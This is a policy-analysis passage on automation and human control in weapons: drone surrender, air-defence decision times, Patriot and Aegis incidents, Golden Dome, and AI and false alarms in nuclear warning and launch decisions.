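Surrender raises a different difficulty because it can make a lawful target unlawful within seconds. Soldiers have surrendered to drones. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS said he saw only drones, and no Ukrainian soldiers, until he gave himself up. A pilot who sees raised hands can turn the drone away, at least before lock-on. Software can do so only if its makers trained it to recognise surrender, including by a wounded man who can't raise his hands. The quadcopters near Bakhmut were set to destroy everything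 they met, so nobody could surrender to them.

The difficulty of recalling a munition after launch is the easiest of these problems to reduce. Designers can make the munition disarm itself after a set time, attack only within a boundary, or abort if it loses contact. Time limits and boundaries have minor drawbacks. Aborting on loss of contact has a serious one, because it lets the enemy defeat the weapon by jamming it, which the onboard software was meant to prevent.

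## Air and missile defence: automatic fire under human supervision

Navies let weapons fire automatically at incoming missiles decades before anyone sent a drone to hunt for trucks. In 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find a missile and shoot at it without an order. Defence was automated first mainly because a crew may have only seconds to respond. Recognising the target is also easier in defence than in attack, because few civilian objects fly towards a warship at several hundred metres per second, and the gun stays near a crew who can switch it off.

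### The engagement time budget

A person can decide only in the time left over from the other steps:

decision time = (distance at detection ÷ missile speed) − classification time − interceptor flight time

Suppose a radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, flying at 1,000 metres per second, so that it will arrive in 30 seconds. If the software takes 5 seconds to classify it and the interceptor takes 10 to reach it, a person has at most 15 seconds to decide. In practice there is less time, because the crew wants to hit the missile some way out, and each kilometre of safety margin removes a second. Reserving time to fire again after a miss removes another 10 seconds, leaving at most 5. If four missiles arrive together, an officer who judges them one after another has less than four seconds for each, even without that reserve.

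A slower missile gives the crew more time, but it can fly low enough to stay below the radar's horizon. For a radar 16 metres above the sea and a missile flying at 4 metres, the horizon is about 25 kilometres away (4.12 × (√16 + √4)). All three threats in the table have the same 15-second deduction.

| Threat | Speed | Distance at detection | Time to arrival | Left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
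| Fast missile | 1,000 m/s | 30 km | 30 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Subsonic missile | 300 m/s | 25 km | 83 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Slow attack drone | 50 m/s | 5 km | 100 seconds | 85 seconds |

In fifteen seconds an officer can stop a launch but has hardly any time to check whether it is justified. In 68 seconds the officer can also look at the track again or call another ship.

The Department of Defense's Directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships or occupied bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but only if they select "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people. A system built to stop missiles therefore qualifies, even though it might mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile.

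### How four systems choose what to shoot

Every air-defence system has to detect an object, classify it, rank it against other threats, assign a weapon and fire. In automatic mode, Phalanx does all of this alone. Its computer checks whether the object is closing, whether its speed fits a missile and whether it can still hit the ship. If the object meets these criteria, the gun fires up to 75 rounds a second. Its radar does not query the transponders that identify friendly aircraft, so the crew has to keep those aircraft out of the way. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both aviators ejected safely.

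Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, tracks well over 100 objects at once and controls several kinds of missile, so ranking threats and assigning weapons to them matter much more. Its crew makes many of the decisions beforehand by writing rules, which the Navy calls doctrine statements. Under one such rule, the system might engage anything that approaches from a certain direction, above a certain speed and below a certain height, and sends no friendly transponder reply. When the crew switches on a rule like this for automatic fire, it pre-authorises those engagements.

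Patriot, a ground-based system that the US Army and many allies use, classifies objects largely by how they move. Its computers can distinguish types of missile and calculate where each missile will land, according to MIT Technology Review. Operators see the results as icons on a screen. Patriot also sends coded queries to aircraft transponders, a method called identification friend or foe (IFF).

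Israel's Iron Dome, built to stop short-range rockets, ranks threats mainly by calculating where each rocket will land. It does not fire at those heading for open ground, which saves interceptors and leaves the crew with fewer decisions.

| System | Modes | What the operator can veto |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Automatic fire, or fire only when the operator presses a button | A burst, in the few seconds that the missile is in range |
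| Aegis | Approval of each launch, or automatic fire under rules the crew has switched on | One launch, or all of them by turning a key |
| Patriot | Semi-automatic, in which the operator orders each launch, or automatic, in which it fires unless the operator intervenes | A launch beforehand, and some interceptors in flight |
| Iron Dome | The operator approves a proposed interception; public accounts differ on how far it can run alone | The proposed interception |

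American air defenders have two orders to stop firing. After "cease fire", crews launch no more interceptors but let those in flight continue. After "hold fire", they also destroy the interceptors in flight if they can.

### Iran Air flight 655

In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. Its Phalanx was on standby and never fired. Captains who served in the Gulf afterwards had a recent example of what could happen if they waited to fire.

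On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 coming to attack. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft might be a threat. Two missiles brought the airliner down and killed all 290 people on board.

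The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computers had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending and had sent a military one. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they saw.

The equipment made the mistake easier to make. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so somebody had to compare successive altitude readings during a gun battle. One operator had probably left his transponder query aimed at the airport, where it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Some later analysts add that the network had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American aircraft that was descending far away. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received the American aircraft's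 data instead of the airliner's.

The captain had nearly 15 times as long to decide as he would have had against the fast missile in the table. But he was also directing another fight and relied on what others told him. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to read the airliner's altitude on the screen twice and see whether it was climbing or descending.

### Patriot in 1991 and 2003

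In February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 Americans in their barracks. GAO's 1992 report, which The Register (2004) reproduces, traced the failure to software in the weapons control computer. The longer the computer ran, the larger its timing error grew. After about 100 hours the error was a third of a second, in which a Scud travels more than half a kilometre, so the radar searched in the wrong place. The Army had warned users about very long running times without telling them how long was too long. The operators had nothing to approve or veto, because the system never presented the Scud as a target.

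During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aviators. The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi missiles. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004), an article about a CBS television investigation, gives three cases out of 12, apparently by counting the F-16 incident as a Patriot attack. It also quotes Robert Riggs, a reporter who travelled with a battery, as saying that operators' screens showed incoming missiles that did not exist and others that were really American aircraft.

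The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas and almost certainly hit every one. The board blamed the shoot-downs on an IFF system that had also performed badly in exercises, and on poor links with other radars, which could leave a battery "very much alone". It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, in which crews had learned to trust the software.

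The board noted that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. If the software misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would flag about four friendly aircraft alongside the nine real missiles, and nearly a third of its missile labels would be false. An operator who had learned to trust the labels would have little reason to suspect this.

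Iraq's air force was grounded, and the physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that there was therefore never a reason to fire at an aeroplane. But a ban on firing at aircraft would not by itself have saved either crew, because the software had labelled both aircraft as missiles.

The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. It accepted that a heavy missile attack would require the automatic protocol. But the crews faced nine missiles in a month, about one every three days, and were using a procedure designed for dozens at once.

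### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and waited for retaliation. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guard unit near Tehran fired two missiles from a Tor, a Russian-made short-range system, at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just taken off from the city's main airport. All 176 people on board died.

According to Iran's investigators, the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner leaving the airport appeared to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator tried to report it but could not reach his command post, and he fired without permission.

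A Canadian government team found no evidence that Iran had planned the attack, but it blamed the officials who had left the airspace open while they expected American retaliation. That criticism seems right, because closing the airspace for a few hours would have protected the airliner from every mistake the air-defence crew made.

### Machine error, crew error and bad procedure

| Case | Machine error | Crew error | Bad procedure |
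|---|---|---|---|
| Flight 655, 1988 | None in the track, but the display hid the climb | Crew misreported the height and the code | Most radio warnings went out on a military frequency the airliner could not receive |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Timing error misplaced the Scud | None known | Army set no clear limit on running time |
| Patriot, 2003 | Software labelled aircraft as missiles, and IFF performed badly | Crews accepted the labels | Protocol suited a much heavier attack |
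| Flight 752, 2020 | None known | Crew misaligned the launcher and fired without permission | Officials left the airspace open |

In the two airliners 466 people died, compared with three in the two aircraft that Patriot shot down, mostly because the airliners were larger. Still, requiring a person to approve every shot would not have saved either airliner, because in both cases a person decided to fire.

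During the 2026 Iran war, three American F-15E fighters went down in a friendly-fire incident over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March, local time. All six aviators survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could mean a ground battery or a fighter, but the incident probably did not involve an automatic battery.

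People familiar with the matter suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 of shooting down the US F-15s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. In June, Iranian state television interviewed three men who said they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack an American base. Binnie (2026), in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*, reports their claim that the intrusion caused the confusion. Iran has an obvious interest in making that claim, but if Iranian aircraft were nearby, their presence would help explain why a pilot fired at friendly ones.

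### IBCS and small drones

The US Army addresses the problem of isolated batteries with the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects radars and launchers so that a crew can fire at a target that only a distant radar detects. Data from a second radar might have led a crew in 2003 to question a wrong label, but the same connection can also carry a wrong label to every launcher.

The Army wants to automate more of the operators' work. In Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025), Major General Frank Lozano, who ran the Army's missile programmes, said the Army would list what people do at each IBCS terminal, define the data behind each action, and then write AI software to process those data. This could save crews much routine work. But if operators mostly confirm what the present software proposes, AI software modelled on their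 actions may also mostly confirm those proposals.

Crews facing small drones often have enough time to respond but cannot tell whose drone it is, or lack permission to fire. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) gives two examples. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights. Staff detected them but could not establish what they were doing, and nobody at the base had the authority to act. In January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, just as a friendly drone was returning. Nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack killed three soldiers.

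In a memo dated 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth tried to speed up counter-drone approvals by calling for faster safety reviews and radio-frequency permits, and for software approvals that take days or weeks instead of months (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version followed on 5 November. Officials must record any delay or refusal of a request to employ counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

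The memo covers permission to buy, field and employ these weapons, and does not appear to change who authorises each shot. It does change officials' incentives, because a refusal now goes on record, while Vincent mentions no similar record of approvals that lead to a friendly aircraft being shot down. Faster approval would have helped at Langley if it had settled who could act. At Tower 22, a soldier with a new weapon would still have needed to tell the two drones apart.

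### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States, now called Golden Dome. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) describes the plan that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, made public in September 2026. The Pentagon would connect existing systems by 2028 to stop a surprise strike on national leaders or an attack by a "rogue" state. A second stage, with newer technology, would follow by 2035.

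The current American defence against intercontinental missiles targets the warhead while it coasts through space. On a flight from North Korea, this phase lasts 20 to 30 minutes, which gives officers some time to confer. The Space Force also wants interceptors in orbit that could hit a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are still burning. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests by August 2026, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Space Systems Command, the Space Force's buying arm, plans a demonstration by 2028.

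Defences have very little time to intercept a missile during its boost phase. Lamb (2026) calculates in *The "Golden Dome"* that a solid-fuel missile from the nearest Russian base could reach Seattle after only 150 seconds of boost. The defence probably could not fire before 45 seconds, even automatically, and would usually need at least 30 more to establish that the rocket was an attacking missile. That leaves 75 seconds for the interceptor's flight. At 5 kilometres per second, it could cover at most 375 kilometres, and each further second of deliberation would reduce its reach by 5 kilometres.

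If each interceptor has a shorter reach, the defence needs more of them, because they orbit the Earth and most are out of range at any moment. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) calls the delay before firing the "release time". Slow decisions, bad weather and delays in sending signals all lengthen it.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) shows how many more interceptors that delay would require. Against four North Korean liquid-fuel missiles, the United States would need about 1,600 interceptors if they fired almost automatically, or 2,200 if somebody had 30 seconds to decide, which is about 20 more for each second of decision time. Against ten missiles, the total rises from 4,000 to 5,500, or 50 more per second. These estimates leave Alaska and some northern cities undefended. Solid-fuel missiles burn out faster, and Lamb estimates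 that defending the whole continental United States against just one of them would take 4,000 interceptors, with 30 seconds for assessment.

According to an American Physical Society account of its 2003 study, even the most optimistic scenarios left "no time for human decisions". The newer figures suggest that a government could gain 30 seconds at a high price. It would then have to work out what a person could usefully check in that time.

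Guetlein said in September 2026 that command and control could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, but that as the threat accelerated, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, said Golden Dome would have to decide without human input against massed or hypersonic missiles (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*).

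Under Guetlein's sliding scale, a surprise attack would arrive while the system was still on its peacetime setting. For boost-phase defence, either somebody must approve the shot within seconds or an earlier order must already allow the interceptors to fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant, who support Golden Dome, ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which shots the system may then take automatically, and what happens if an adversary learns how to trigger the change. They want officials to write and rehearse these rules before the first interceptor is in orbit.

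The first large tests, in 2026, checked software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). Even if the links work, officials still have to decide when the system may issue an order to fire. Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contract awards for a rule for this, or a test of one, and found neither.

An advance order would also have to cover the consequences of a hit. An interceptor can stop a missile's engines without destroying its warhead, which may then fall short and explode in China, Russia or Canada. The United States might also mistake another country's satellite launch for a missile and attack the rocket, possibly while nuclear warning crews are assessing the same launch.

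Congress has limited who may decide to engage a target in missile defence. Toh (2025) explains in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions* that the defence act for fiscal 2026 classifies this decision as an "inherently governmental function", which only federal employees or the armed forces may perform. The provision stops a contractor from selling interceptions as a subscription service. As Toh describes it, the provision does not specify how close to the launch the decision must come, so an officer who switched the interceptors to automatic fire hours earlier might well satisfy it.

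## Warning of missile attack and the decision to launch nuclear weapons

A Patriot crew that trusts a wrong label may shoot down one aircraft. If a nuclear warning crew makes the same mistake, a president may order a nuclear strike, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

The danger is greatest under launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. Supporters argue that an enemy who expected the United States to wait might hope to destroy American missile silos and command posts first. Opponents reply that the order would rest entirely on sensor reports, because no warhead would have exploded yet.

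### From a satellite to the President

The first sign of an attack would be heat from a missile's engines. Infrared satellites detect this heat within minutes of lift-off, according to Cortino and Murphy (2026) in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. Crews at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado then have to establish whether it came from a missile.

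*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) describes the procedures of missile-warning crews, using a 2011 document from US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. Newer instructions may have replaced the 2011 document. It lists the aurora, solar glare and interference as things that can look like a launch, and states that the potential for anomalous reports "can never be eliminated". The crews see roughly six to 20 missiles on an uneventful shift, but combatants in recent wars may have fired hundreds in a day.

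The crews also work out whether the missile threatens North America. As the missile climbs above the horizon, radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland or Britain should pick it up. The military calls this check "dual phenomenology" because it relies on two independent sources that use different physical principles. Sunlight that causes a false detection by an infrared camera, for example, should not affect a radar. The commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command, then assesses whether North America is under attack.

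If the warning still looks serious, the President joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who describe the possible attack and the options. The Congressional Research Service explains that the President can choose a prepared war plan from a satchel that an aide carries, and proves his identity with codes on a card. Strategic Command then carries out the order. The President may ask for advice, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule him.

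A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast about 15. The other times in this table are illustrative, based on the assumptions that officers need two minutes to brief the President after the radar report and that sending and carrying out a launch order takes seven minutes.

| | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
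| Satellite detects the launch | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
| Radar confirms it | Minute 12 | Minute 6 |
| Officers finish briefing the President | Minute 14 | Minute 8 |
| Last moment for an order before impact | Minute 23 | Minute 8 |
| Time to decide | 9 minutes | None |
| Time to decide if the briefing relies on satellites alone and ends at minute 5 | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |

The nine-minute figure is consistent with some analysts' estimate that a president would have less than ten. If the missile comes from the submarine, a president who waits for the radar has no time to launch before impact.

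The president doesn't have to launch before impact, however. American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, and bombers can leave their bases early. Critics of prompt launch would therefore give up the option of launching before impact and wait for better information. Defenders of the option say that a president can already choose to wait, and would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. This argument is persuasive in quiet times, when a surprise attack seems absurd, but less so in a crisis.

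When warning troops overseas, regional commanders accept more false reports in return for speed because short-range missiles arrive so quickly. This is sensible if the response is to take cover. An operator must take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime, but the site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. The regional and nuclear warning systems share satellites and ground stations, and Hayes worries that an error in one could spread to the other.

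### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule, which gave the odds that a truck was a launcher, also gives the odds that a nuclear alarm is real. Suppose that an attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on a given day, and that the satellites detect 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000.

Over 100 million such days, there would be 1,000 attacks. The satellites would detect 990 of them and raise about 100,000 false alarms, so about 1% of alarms would be real.

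Suppose there is also a radar that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. Both systems would detect about 980 of the attacks, and both would give a false alarm on about 100 of the other days. If both report an attack, the chance that it is real is about 91%.

That improvement depends on the two systems' errors being independent. Suppose that one in ten of the satellites' false alarms has a cause that also produces a false radar report, such as a faulty computer that processes data from both. Both systems would then report the same false attack about 10,000 times instead of 100.

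| Chance of attack that day, before any alarm | One sensor type reports an attack | Two independent types report it | Two types report it, but share a tenth of their false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 91% | 9% |
| 1 in 100, in a crisis | 91% | 99.99% | 99% |

In a crisis, an alarm from one type of sensor gives the same 91% probability of attack that required alarms from two types on an ordinary day, because an attack was already more likely before the alarm. If leaders put that prior chance at 1 in 100 when it is really 1 in 100,000, they will think an attack is 91% likely when the probability is only 1%. The error would come from their political judgement, so no improvement to the satellites would correct it.

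### The false alarms of 1979, 1980, 1983 and 1995

Most suspicious signals receive only a routine check. Hayes cites figures showing that the number of American conferences to evaluate possible threats increased fourfold between the late 1970s and the early 1980s. Only six events led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers.

One false alarm took place on 9 November 1979, when screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a training scenario had entered the live warning system. Missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert after about six minutes. NORAD later moved its software testing to a separate site.

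On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. A 46-cent computer chip had failed in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to other command posts. Those messages normally reported zero missiles, and the faulty chip replaced some zeros with twos. The numbers made no sense as an attack and differed between command posts, and NORAD's own sensors showed no launches. The fault recurred three days later. NORAD then added error checks to the messages, which the original design should have included.

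In the most famous case, on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Its sensors had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted the new system and thought that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that Petrov decided not to alert his superiors, but Petrov said in interviews that he telephoned them and reported a false alarm. Some minutes later, the ground radars had still detected nothing.

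On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket rising off Norway that resembled a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket for studying the aurora. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crew. The alarm went up to President Boris Yeltsin, who opened his nuclear briefcase and conferred with his defence minister and the chief of the general staff. Radar crews kept tracking the rocket until it was clearly heading away from Russia. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin ever came close to ordering a launch.

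### Did human judgement save the day?

People often cite Petrov's response to the 1983 alarm as proof that a human must stay in the loop. That alarm supports the conclusion better than those of 1979, 1980 and 1995 do. In 1979 and 1980, officers followed their procedures by calling a conference and comparing the screens with the sensors. A duty officer of ordinary judgement could have done the same. In 1995, a false alarm went up to the President, as the procedure required, and a few more minutes of radar data resolved it.

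Even in 1983, Petrov was one of several safeguards. He had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, senior officers would have had to assess his report, and the lack of any radar detection would have been evidence against an attack. But relations with Washington were very bad that autumn, and Soviet leaders might not have waited for radar evidence.

Petrov's reasoning added a belief about how a real American attack would begin, which the sensors could not supply. Suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show that few. Seeing only five missiles then divides the odds of an attack by 50. If a warning from one sensor during a crisis has made the chance of an attack 91%, the small number of missiles lowers it to about 17%. The result depends on Petrov being right about American war plans. An officer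 who wrongly believed that a small first salvo was likely could have used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion.

People also helped to cause the alarms by letting training data into a live system and failing to pass on Norway's notice. Four safe endings are a small sample. If each alarm had carried a one in four chance of a launch, there would still have been about a 32% chance that all four ended safely.

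These cases are stronger evidence for having independent sensors, and enough time to consult them, than for relying on individual intuition. It is still worth keeping a person in the chain, because some false alarms, like the one in 1983, will look technically sound. That person needs permission to doubt a warning and a second source to check it against.

### New satellites and machine learning

The United States is replacing much of its warning equipment. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force has retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, which began launching in the 1970s. A new generation of satellites in very high and polar orbits is due to replace the current system, which has been in service since 2011. Its first launch had already slipped to 2026, according to Albon (2025) in *Space Force’s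 first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026*.

The Space Force wants many more satellites in low and medium orbits. An enemy would find it harder to blind many satellites than a few, and satellites closer to Earth can track the dimmer objects that remain after a missile's engines stop. Part of this network is still at an early stage. In November 2026, the contractor Kratos had just completed a review of what its part of the system must do (Singsit, 2026, *Kratos completes SRR for US Space Force missile-warning programme*). The Congressional Budget Office estimates that running and modernising the whole nuclear command system will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service.

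More sensors will produce more data than people can examine, which is the main practical argument for machine learning. The present system is already partly automated, but people still interpret the results. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes several uses that go further:

- In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to remove false missile tracks.
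- Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known missiles.
- It could look for odd sensor readings that suggest a fault. A check of this kind might have caught the chip in 1980, though so would much simpler software.

Peck (2026) reports in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also asked companies for AI that combines satellite, radar and other intelligence and finds connections analysts might miss. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) expect AI to be used in nuclear command mainly for warning and decision support, and secondarily for targeting. They infer this from official documents and research because most details are secret. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, called AI "central" to the modernisation in 2025, but insisted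 that people would keep the final say on nuclear use.

Better filtering could help a great deal. If software cut the satellites' false alarms from one day in 1,000 to one in 10,000 and still detected 99% of attacks, an alarm on an ordinary day would be real about 9% of the time instead of 1%.

Using one model for both sensor types could reverse that gain. Suppose the model cuts false alarms from the satellites and the radar tenfold, but a tenth of those that remain now affect both. The two would then give a false alarm together on about one day in 100,000, compared with one in a million when they were separate. A joint alarm would be real only about half the time, down from 91%, but tests of each sensor separately would show only that it had improved.

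No large nuclear missile attack has ever taken place, so developers can only train software on test flights, space launches, conventional wars and simulations. How well the software would recognise a real attack is largely a guess, particularly if the attacker disguised it as something else.

### Predicting an attack days ahead

Some officials hope for much earlier warning. In July 2021, after an experiment with software that searched many kinds of data for unusual activity, General Glen VanHerck, then head of NORAD, said the software could give commanders days of warning instead of minutes or hours. It might detect more cars than usual at a base, or a submarine preparing to leave port. Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads Strategic Command, says AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst spots them, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*.

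Software could plausibly spot a submarine preparing to leave port, but predicting an attack also requires knowing why it is leaving, and most submarines leave for other reasons. If software flagged 80% of attacks three days ahead and also flagged 1% of ordinary days, and the chance of an attack on any given day were 1 in 100,000, about one flag in 1,250 would precede a real attack. Neither VanHerck's experiment nor Correll's remarks include a measured success rate for predicting attacks, and one would be very hard to obtain because there are no past nuclear missile attacks to test against.

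A warning that is nearly always wrong can still be useful if the response takes little effort and carries little risk, such as moving a satellite or calling the other government. Extra days of warning also give people time to investigate. False warnings are more dangerous when the response is more aggressive. The New Republic describes growing use of AI in a doctrine called "left of launch", which aims to stop missiles before they are fired. Under that doctrine, a false prediction could prompt an attack on a country that had no plan to launch.

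A false prediction could also make leaders expect an attack, and they would then find a single satellite alarm far more convincing.

The Soviet Union tried something similar with Operation RYAN, which began in 1981. The KGB told its officers abroad to report signs of a coming nuclear attack, such as lights on late in ministries, and used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. Some officers sent alarming reports that they did not believe, because Moscow had asked for them. A modern system would have much better data, but it could suffer from the same problem if its operators mostly collect signs of attack and rarely record innocent explanations.

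### Who can order a launch

In Russia the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. The defence minister and the chief of the general staff also have nuclear briefcases, but public sources do not make clear whether either must agree. Russian doctrine allows a nuclear response to reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way, so it permits launch on warning.

Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". It was designed to retaliate if a nuclear attack kills the leadership. According to former Soviet officers, three conditions must hold: leaders have switched the system on in a crisis, sensors detect nuclear explosions on Russian soil, and links to the high command have failed. A small crew in a deep bunker can then launch rockets that fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving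 missiles.

Soviet designers considered a version of Perimeter without the crew, but by these accounts the leadership rejected it. A Russian general said in 2011 that the system was still in service, but outsiders cannot verify how much of it is now automatic. If the accounts are right, Perimeter is a form of pre-authorisation in which a few officers, who may know very little about the war, decide whether to use it. The United States also had rockets in the Cold War that could broadcast orders when other links had failed.

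Perimeter might make a mistaken launch less likely in one way: a leader who trusts it can wait out a doubtful warning, because retaliation would follow even if he died. Certain retaliation can also serve as a threat, and in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. A leader who has handed the decision to a machine can't easily back down, which gives an opponent more reason to believe the threat but is dangerous if the machine is wrong.

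China's top leadership holds launch authority through the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. For decades China kept a small force, stored most warheads apart from their missiles and planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack. The Pentagon now believes that China is moving towards launch on warning, which Chinese writings call "early warning counterstrike". The evidence includes infrared satellites, large radars and hundreds of new silos for solid-fuel missiles, which crews can fire quickly. In its 2025 report on the Chinese military, the Pentagon estimates that the satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes.

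Beijing has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Launch on warning is consistent with that promise if the warning is right, but if it is false, China would be using them first while believing that it was second. China's warning crews have less experience than American or Russian ones, and the newness of the Soviet satellites contributed to the false alarm of 1983. Saltini and colleagues also see an advantage in a newer system, because China can adopt modern technology without fitting it into Cold War equipment.

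Britain and France have much less reason to hurry, because each keeps at least one missile submarine hidden at sea and so does not need to fire before an attack lands. The British prime minister and the French president each hold launch authority. The prime minister also writes sealed letters instructing submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

In 2022 the two countries joined the United States in pledging to keep human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Britain has separately promised that humans will keep political control of its nuclear weapons, however it uses AI.

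### Rules on AI in nuclear command

The word "informing" extends the 2022 pledge to the steps before a launch order, while most other rules concentrate on the order itself.

| Rule or pledge | What it says | Legal force | Does it reach the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French pledge, 2022 | Humans stay involved in informing and executing the decision | Political pledge | Yes, in general terms |
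| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | No |
| US defence act for fiscal 2025, section 1638 | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" | Statement of policy in a statute | Possibly, if warning checks count as safeguards |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear-armed states should keep human control and oversight of command systems | Not binding | Yes, in general terms |
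| Senate committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 | AI may not make a decision to launch or detonate | None unless Congress passes it | No |

The Biden-Xi statement was the first of its kind between the two countries, and it was easy for both to make because neither wanted to let a machine start a nuclear war. It did not define control or provide a means of verification. A foreign inspector could hardly check compliance, because a software update may leave nothing visible from outside.

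There was less agreement at the United Nations. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution in November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December. The United States and Russia, which have by far the largest nuclear arsenals, voted against it, although the text was close to what American officials say they already do. A state may object to outside oversight, or to other wording, without wanting an automatic launch.

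Section 1638 also mentions the validation of messages from command authorities and the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. However, its wording, "should not compromise", is weaker than a ban, and the Congressional Research Service describes the provision as a policy statement.

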